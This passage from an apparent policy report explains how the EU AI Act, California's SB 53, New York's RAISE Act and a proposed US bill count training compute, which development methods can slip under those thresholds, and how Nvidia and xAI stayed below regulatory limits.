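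EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (roughly, the potential for large-scale harm) if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but promising good safeguards isn't enough, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

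### Estimating the total

For a language model, developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

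For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This is above the EU threshold for systemic risk and below California's. A model of the same size would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

Data counts each time a model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples had 61 billion tokens of training data but trained on them 164 times, so the count was about 10 trillion tokens.

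The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number in use. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its compute would fall to 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the EU threshold. An outsider who knew only its full size would overestimate its compute tenfold.

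A developer can also calculate its compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, would perform about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 84 days at half their top speed. At 35% of top speed, the total would be 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The number of chips and the dates are fairly easy to establish, but the figure for average speed comes from the developer's own logs.

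The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who honestly estimates 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold. Another developer might try several methods and report the lowest estimate. The guidelines expect developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which would help an investigator tell the two cases apart.

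### What enters the European total

The Commission counts compute differently for each threshold. For the lower one, it counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold, it counts in principle all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and generating private synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100.

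Suppose a main training run takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, fine-tuning takes 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> and generating private synthetic data takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The main run is below the systemic-risk threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> is above it.

Under the guidelines, the Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model, so the developer can't restart the count by renaming each stage. If a developer merges existing models or starts from one, the original training compute counts too.

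Developers can leave out the compute used for tests of the finished model, failed experiments, and publicly available synthetic data. Some of these exclusions make sense. If safety tests counted, for instance, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to run fewer of them. Developers can also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is therefore one of several ways to build a capable model with a low compute count.

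If an unrelated company modifies a model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original, the Commission holds that company responsible for the modified model. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third.

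If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model. This can make the test much stricter.

The one-third test leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and another adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The combined total of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> is over the threshold. But the first company has not crossed it alone, and the second has added less than a third, so on a plain reading of the guidelines neither has to notify the Commission. If the second company was working on behalf of the first, the Commission would count all the compute as the first company's. Investigators would probably need contracts or correspondence between the two companies to prove that relationship.

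### Compute and company size in US law

California's much shorter definition counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful answers.) The statute does not specify whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to integer arithmetic. The EU figure refers only to floating-point operations, though the Commission counts them equally at every precision.

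SB 53 calls a company a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a corporate group can't avoid it by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

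The compute test counts the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and does not mention affiliates. If one subsidiary trained a model with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a sister company added 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the model would be over the threshold, but each company could argue that it had not used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might well treat them as one developer. The statute would be clearer if it added up affiliates' compute as it does their revenue.

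New York's law originally defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, according to JD Supra's description of the December 2025 version. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law but wanted clearer wording, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

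Revenue is easier to check than spending on compute, because it appears in a company's accounts, but it is a poorer guide to how dangerous the company's models are. A hypothetical start-up might have spent $2 billion on AI, including $400 million on compute for a frontier model, and earned $20 million in total. It would have been a large developer under New York's original law, but it would have only the lighter duties under California's law and the amended New York law.

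The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would combine the two kinds of test. A company above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would count as large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Licensed outside organisations would assess companies in a higher tier, set at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The invented start-up would still not count as large because its revenue is too low.

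The bill's future is uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and one of its two sponsors, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November the other sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

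### What developers report, and when

Under all of these laws, developers make the first count themselves. In the EU, they should estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they have to plan the run and reserve chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, they must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks, so the notice can be due before training is complete. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it.

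A developer whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't need to notify the Commission, but should keep tracking compute during and after training in case the total rises. If a developer fails to give a required notice, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and impose a fine.

The Commission can still obtain compute figures for many models just below the systemic-risk threshold, because developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes training compute and provide it on request. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, so the regulator may have no official record of the compute used to train those models.

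The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

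The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security and outside evaluations, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. As described there, neither set covered how companies had counted their compute.

California doesn't require a developer to tell the state when it crosses the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages, but the report doesn't have to state the training compute. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services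 regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. Officials can learn a good deal from these reports about companies that accept they are covered, but a company that has wrongly decided it isn't covered would not file them.

Illinois's audits have the same limitation. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier models to evaluate their compliance and internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This will probably improve record-keeping at the companies that hire one. But a company that believes or pretends it is below the threshold has no duty to hire an auditor who might find the mistake.

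### Terms still open to interpretation

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. The guidelines exclude compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research on more efficient training. This exclusion is clear when a developer discards an experimental model and keeps only the lesson, but harder to apply if some of the experiment's data ends up in the final training run.

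The type of model also matters. SB 53 covers only models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The Commission exempts a model that can competently do only a narrow range of tasks, even if it was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This makes sense for its examples, which include speech transcription and weather modelling. But a developer could relabel a fairly general model as a specialist one, and no formula determines how many tasks make a model general.

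EU duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and the Commission includes models a company keeps for its own use if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company might argue that a model it uses only for research meets neither condition. SB 53 depends less on release, because a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts training.

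The EU's compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, even though the standard for an advanced model changes over time. A developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model falls short of "the most advanced models", which becomes easier for a given model as its competitors improve. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission had also given low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the main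 changes were delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems and a ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would exempt developers whose models had become ordinary. But if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to lower the threshold to cover them.

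California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law will apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

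## Which ways of building a model escape the count, and what would close the gaps?

A compute threshold works best for a model that one company trains from scratch, in one run, on one cluster of chips. Many developers now start from an existing model, train on another model's outputs, or let the finished model work longer on each answer. All these methods can produce a capable model with a lower compute count.

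Developers mostly use these methods because they are cheaper or faster. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies facing US export controls have obvious reasons to save compute. A developer's use of one of these methods therefore does not prove that it is trying to avoid oversight.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (January 2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos treat four such methods as possible gaps in the law and propose a counting rule for each. Their figures are rough because they come from earlier experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings.

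### Further training of an existing model

Developers usually pre-train a language model on a huge body of text to give it general abilities, then fine-tune it. Both stages use the same kind of arithmetic, so a developer could do a second large training run and call it fine-tuning. If a rule compares each run with the threshold separately, the second run makes the model more capable without raising the count.

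Suppose a base model takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and later training takes 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Each figure is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but the total is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The simplest remedy is to add up the compute from every stage, as the EU does when one developer carries out both stages.

Counting all later training would create paperwork for trivial changes. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training. At the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest counting later training only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

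They derive this figure from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.15. Because the error has a standard deviation of about 1%, they look for a 2% fall to be confident that the model has really improved. The compute has to grow by a factor of:

0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup> ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. The table compares their rule with a full count and with the EU's one-third test, which applies when an unrelated company does the later training.

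| Base model (FLOP) | Later training (FLOP) | Later training as a share of base | Total (FLOP) | Count everything | 15% rule | One-third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 50% | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Over | Over | Over |
| 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 30% | 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Over | Over | Under |
| 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11% | 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Over | Under | Under |

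The 15% limit applies to all later training combined. Otherwise a developer could add 14% at a time and nearly double the compute in five rounds.

### Reinforcement learning

The 15% rule assumes that later training improves a model about as much, per operation, as pre-training does. Reinforcement learning can improve some abilities much more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard maths problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for pre-training, so the 15% rule would have ignored it. (Some of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each answer.)

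Whether the 15% rule covered the reinforcement learning of another model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would depend on which estimate a regulator accepted. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the compute used at 3.75% of pre-training compute, while Epoch AI puts it at about 20%. During this training, the model's score on a maths competition rose from 10% to 71%.

One difficulty is deciding which operations to include, because the model has to write answers and a scoring system has to rate them before the developer updates the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter and token for generating answers, two for comparing them with a reference model, and six for updating the model:

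C = (2 + 2 + 6) × P × D = 10 × P × D

P is again the number of parameters in use, and D now covers the tokens in both questions and answers. A developer that counts only the updates reports 60% of the total. That share falls if the developer discards many answers. If it generates ten answers for each one it trains on, and runs the comparison only on the answer it keeps, the updates account for 6 of every 28 operations, or about 21%.

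A rule could close this gap by counting all the answers generated, including those the developer throws away. That would require more record-keeping. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that makes AI coding tools, describes separate sets of workers for generating answers and for training, so records of the training work alone would leave out much of the compute. Epoch AI adds that existing rules also leave out the compute used to build reward models, which score the answers.

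Further training of an existing model can now use far more compute than the original training did. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said that roughly a quarter of the total compute came from the Kimi base, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. For the next version, 85% of the compute went into additional training, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. That version scored within one percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on two public coding tests. If its base had taken 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (an invented figure), the total including the base would have been 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

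There is no sign that Cursor was trying to stay below a threshold. It says it chose Kimi after testing candidate models for coding knowledge and how well they ran. It has also announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which a company trying to keep its count low would be unlikely to do.

Regulators could give each operation of reinforcement learning more weight than one of pre-training, but the right weight is hard to determine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. On a long task, the model may write a million tokens before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. The article suggests that the gains are deep but narrow, which would fit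 the large improvements in maths and science. A weight that suited a model's gains in maths could greatly overstate its abilities elsewhere. It seems more practical to weight both kinds of operation equally and drop the 15% exemption for the original developer, which already has the records.

### Learning from another model

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher model, generate its outputs and train the student model on them. A rule that counts only the student's training leaves out most of the compute behind the student's abilities.

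Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this way can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. Their estimate also covers two related techniques, in which an already trained AI agent gives a new one a head start. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, or 2.5 times less. In another, new agents matched an earlier agent with 10 to 15 times less compute, but the saving fell to between two and five times when they had to surpass it. The tenfold estimate therefore fits matching an existing model better than surpassing it.

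They propose two rules. The first would apply the full duties to any model built from a teacher above the threshold, whatever the model's own count. New York's original law did something similar. The second would lower the threshold tenfold for any model built from a teacher, to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the EU. It would cover a student trained with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP from a teacher that took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which the first rule would miss because the teacher is below the current threshold.

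Both rules could cover models much weaker than their teachers. A small phone model that learned a few skills from a very large one could face the same duties. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on standard tests, so their scores may exaggerate their abilities. A developer may also be unable to trace every teacher, since public web text now includes a lot of writing by AI models.

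The EU guidelines leave out the teacher model's training compute when assessing a distilled model for systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), however, they count that compute when deciding whether the distilled model is general-purpose. A clear statement of when the teacher's compute counts would help honest developers as well as regulators.

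A company could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model below the threshold. Harned raised this possibility under EU law in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, but noted that regulators can also classify a model by its capabilities. To close the gap, a rule would have to count unreleased teacher models, so developers would have to disclose models they use only internally.

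Keeping a teacher model unreleased doesn't prove that a developer is trying to avoid oversight. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth, which still had no release date in March 2026. VentureBeat cites reports that Meta's own teams weren't convinced Behemoth was enough of an improvement to release. Developers commonly distil large models into smaller ones because the smaller ones are faster and cheaper to run.

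### Enlarging a smaller model

In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at 20 to 76%, depending on the method. Adding the smaller model's compute to the total, as the EU probably would, does not always close this gap. In one experiment, expansion halved the compute needed to reach a given performance, and training the small starting model took only 1% of the total. Almost all the saving came from more efficient training, so counting the small model's compute would have added little.

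They therefore propose a lower threshold for enlarged models. For the EU, it would be 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to allow for the largest savings. The difficulty is that the right figure depends on the method. If expansion saves a share *s* of the compute, a model enlarged and trained with C operations is equivalent to one trained from scratch with:

C ÷ (1 − *s*)

If a method saves 20% of the compute, a model that took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have taken 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> without it, which is still below the EU threshold. With a 50% saving, the figure is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and with a 76% saving it is 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, both above the threshold. The 76% saving comes from an image model, and the same method saved only 39% and 60% on two language models.

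A special threshold for enlarged models may also be unfair. A better training algorithm can save as much compute as expansion, and the EU and California do not adjust a model's count for that saving. The special threshold would also encourage developers to switch to an equally efficient method that the rule doesn't mention. If expansion became common, lowering the threshold for every model would be simpler.

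### Spending more compute on answers

Training counts also leave out the compute a finished model uses to produce each answer. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and have it reason at length or generate many answers, from which the best is chosen.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on an answer can cut the training compute a model needs by a factor of about 100. For maths and coding, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much can cut it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They propose converting the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the count. In their example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP normally needs about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP to generate a token. If the developer raises that to 10<sup>14</sup>, the model's count would rise a hundredfold to 10<sup>26</sup>, well above the EU threshold.

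The conversion works only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that many methods plateau, after which more answering compute brings no benefit. A model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But reinforcement learning can raise that plateau by teaching models to use longer answers well. Epoch AI notes that it lets models do some tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of answering compute. A modest amount of later training can therefore greatly widen the answering gap.

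The amount of reinforcement learning needed to match extra answering compute is very uncertain. The researcher Toby Ord calculated from OpenAI's charts that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more answering compute. Epoch AI considers the evidence thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and newer algorithms have probably improved the returns.

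This method is expensive for a company with many customers, which limits its use. On the figures above, a 1,000-token answer would take 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so about a billion answers would use up the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP the developer saved in training. A small group that wanted 10,000 answers to dangerous questions would need only 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

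A rule that counted the compute a model uses to answer requests would be hard to apply, because the same model could fall below the threshold when it gives short answers and above it when a user asks it to do more work. The developer might not know about the extra work, especially if users run the model on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run, as *Beyond Training* points out.

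*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a second, lower threshold instead. A law could, for example, apply the lower threshold to developers that sell or test a model with unusually high limits on the compute it can use to answer. This would avoid monitoring every request, but it would not cover a user who builds a system to run an ordinary model thousands of times.

Users can also combine models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers linked six openly available models and got better results than GPT-4o on a test of written answers. Each model was trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A rule that counted the models' combined training compute would cover such a system, but it would also cover many ordinary products that send different tasks to different models.

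### Training across several sites

Splitting a training run between data centres can help a developer avoid a rule that applies to each cluster or cloud provider separately, but it does not lower a count that covers the whole run.

The revoked US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for clusters in a single data centre, equivalent to about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at top speed. Two sites with 60,000 of these chips each would fall below the threshold, but together they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 20 days at half their top speed. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same threshold but did not require the chips to be in one data centre.

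Rules that require cloud providers to identify large customers have a similar weakness. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warns that if a threshold applied to each facility, developers would know exactly how small to make each part of a training run. It also notes that the sites have to exchange updates to the model constantly, and that delays in the cables between them slow the work. Reinforcement learning needs fewer such exchanges, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so it may be easier to split across sites.

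An aggregation rule would add up all the compute that a customer and its affiliates use for one model, across every site and provider. But providers would have to share confidential customer records with each other or with a regulator. They might also have to identify many small customers, since a small order could be part of a larger run.

Most developers who train across several sites probably have no interest in hiding the total compute. A company may find it easier to get two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one, and universities that each have too few chips for a large run can pool them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* considers secret frontier training very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. That argument is weaker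 for a run that openly uses several sites and stays below the local threshold at each one.

### Dividing work between companies

Companies can also split a model's development by stage, with one training the base model and another training it further. If a law counts only the compute each company has used, both may stay below the threshold, like the two California subsidiaries in the earlier example.

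A rule could add up all the compute that went into a model and make the company that controls the final version responsible. Composer 2 shows why the choice of company matters. Moonshot trained the base model, Kimi, Cursor did the later training, and Fireworks AI hosted the system Cursor used, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor was in the best position to add up the total, because Moonshot had already released Kimi publicly and did not control what others built with it, while Fireworks supplied a service.

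To do that, the final company needs the earlier developer's compute figures, and the regulator needs to know which base model the company used. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. VentureBeat reported that a software developer discovered the connection within hours by intercepting a request that contained the model's name. Moonshot said the use was authorised, and Cursor's co-founder called the omission a mistake. A counting rule would have to require companies to declare their base models, even when they would rather keep suppliers private.

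### The effect on small firms

The main objection to counting the compute used to train a model's ancestors is that it could bring small firms under rules meant for the largest developers. Suppose a start-up adapts an open model that took 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and uses only 10<sup>21</sup> of its own. Adding the two figures puts its version above the EU threshold, although the start-up used less than 0.003% of the total compute.

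Pistillo and Villalobos reply that the 15% exemption would protect such firms. They estimate that training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs around $100 million, so 15% would cost about $15 million, which only large organisations could afford. They also counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 with models above 10<sup>24</sup>.

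This reply is weaker in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower. Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs $7 million to $10 million. Adding 15% to a model just below the EU threshold would therefore cost $1 million to $1.5 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The one-third test lets such a firm add more compute before the duties apply, and a revenue test like California's could exempt it from the heaviest ones. Regulators could also limit the firm's duties to the changes it made and let it rely on the original developer's documentation for the rest.

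The proposed tenfold reduction for distilled models is harder to defend on these grounds. A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cover models that, by Clark's figures, cost about $1 million to train, and compute has become cheaper since. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that many more developers could start using such techniques, and note that a team of six built Orca, one of the distilled models in their evidence.

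Counting everything that contributed to a model wouldn't make sense either. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research and development compute goes into work other than final training runs, such as experiments. If all of that counted, a small firm training a modest model could cross a threshold because it had tried and rejected many designs first.

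## Have AI companies stayed below thresholds on purpose?

A low compute count alone doesn't show why a developer stayed below a threshold. In five recent cases, an AI company or its chip supplier stayed outside a rule and left some public record of its reasons. Only one of the five openly designed a product around the threshold.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, chiefly to slow military uses of AI. An AI chip needed a licence if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on.

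Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes a second. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but links of only 400 gigabytes a second. The company told Reuters that the A800 met the government's clear test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia later made the H800 from its much faster H100 in the same way, cutting the links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

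Slower links make large training runs less efficient, but good engineers can hide much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its technical report of December 2024 describes software that keeps the chips calculating while data is in transit. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It performed about as well as leading American models of the time, so most of the risk remained despite the H800's slower links.

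In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, so every chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slow its links. The department also added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This limit guarded against splitting, because half a chip has half the score and half the area, and therefore the same density. Half an A100 would score only 2,496, but its density would still be about 6.0, above the new limit of 5.92. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling chips in a lower band of scores and densities to China.

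Nvidia then prepared three more chips for the Chinese market. The research firm SemiAnalysis published their specifications in November 2023, and each chip was just below one of the lower band's limits.

| Chip | Nearest limit | Chip's figure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Score of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| L2 | Score of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |

Three chips are too few for a bunching test, but the test is unnecessary here because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company was working closely with the government to create products that complied with its rules.

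The H20 reduced the risk more than the H800 had. Its top speed is about 15% of an H100's, so it is poorly suited to large training runs. However, it reads from its memory faster than an H100 (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35), and memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can produce answers. A rule based only on processing therefore missed much of the H20's value for running models, which grew as developers began to use more compute for each answer.

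US officials disagreed about whether this kind of redesign was acceptable. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off so that China could use it for AI, she would put export controls on it the next day. A few days later she said Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China for ordinary commercial use. The second remark supports Nvidia's position. Under an export limit, a manufacturer may still sell products that fall below it, so a company that builds a weaker product to fit may be doing what the government intended.

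In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. The government reversed course that summer, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing score. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for such chips case by case. Lau and colleagues report that by November members of both parties were pushing for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. They also describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, this was evasion of the rule, unrelated to how Nvidia designed its chips.

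Nvidia stayed below the limits on purpose. The A800 and H800 closely fit the definition of threshold gaming, because Nvidia kept their processing power and changed only the feature that would exempt them from the rule. The H20 is a mixed case, since it was much weaker for training models but not for running them. Nvidia did not hide this, and its chips complied with the rules in force when it designed them.

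### xAI's gas turbines

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. A company normally needs an air permit before installing large turbines, and the permit can require pollution controls. Federal rules exempt certain portable engines that stay in one place for less than a year. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues the permits in Memphis, said at first that it had no authority over turbines that stayed for 364 days or less.

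The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, photographed the site from the air in March 2025 and counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 421 megawatts. The city's mayor said only 15 were in use. The center's thermal images from April seemed to show heat coming from 33. xAI said its temporary generators complied with all applicable laws.

A turbine emits the same nitrogen oxides on a trailer as on a concrete base, and these irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. A short stay reduces the total pollution, but 364 days is long enough to do most of a year's harm. Neighbours also lose the protection of a permit while the turbines are running.

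xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to keep 15 turbines, and the health department granted it in July. The federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the broader exemption in January 2026, when new standards for gas turbines made clear that companies could not treat such machines as exempt portable engines. By then xAI had done much the same in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. It ran turbines there without an air permit while it sought permission for 41 permanent ones, and the state's regulator also accepted that temporary units were exempt.

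xAI had an obvious reason to use turbines that had nothing to do with permits, because it wanted electricity quickly. That doesn't explain why it started them before it had a permit. The "temporary" label let it do so, and xAI relied on the label at a second site after lawyers had challenged it at the first. This looks like relabelling, with some help from timing.

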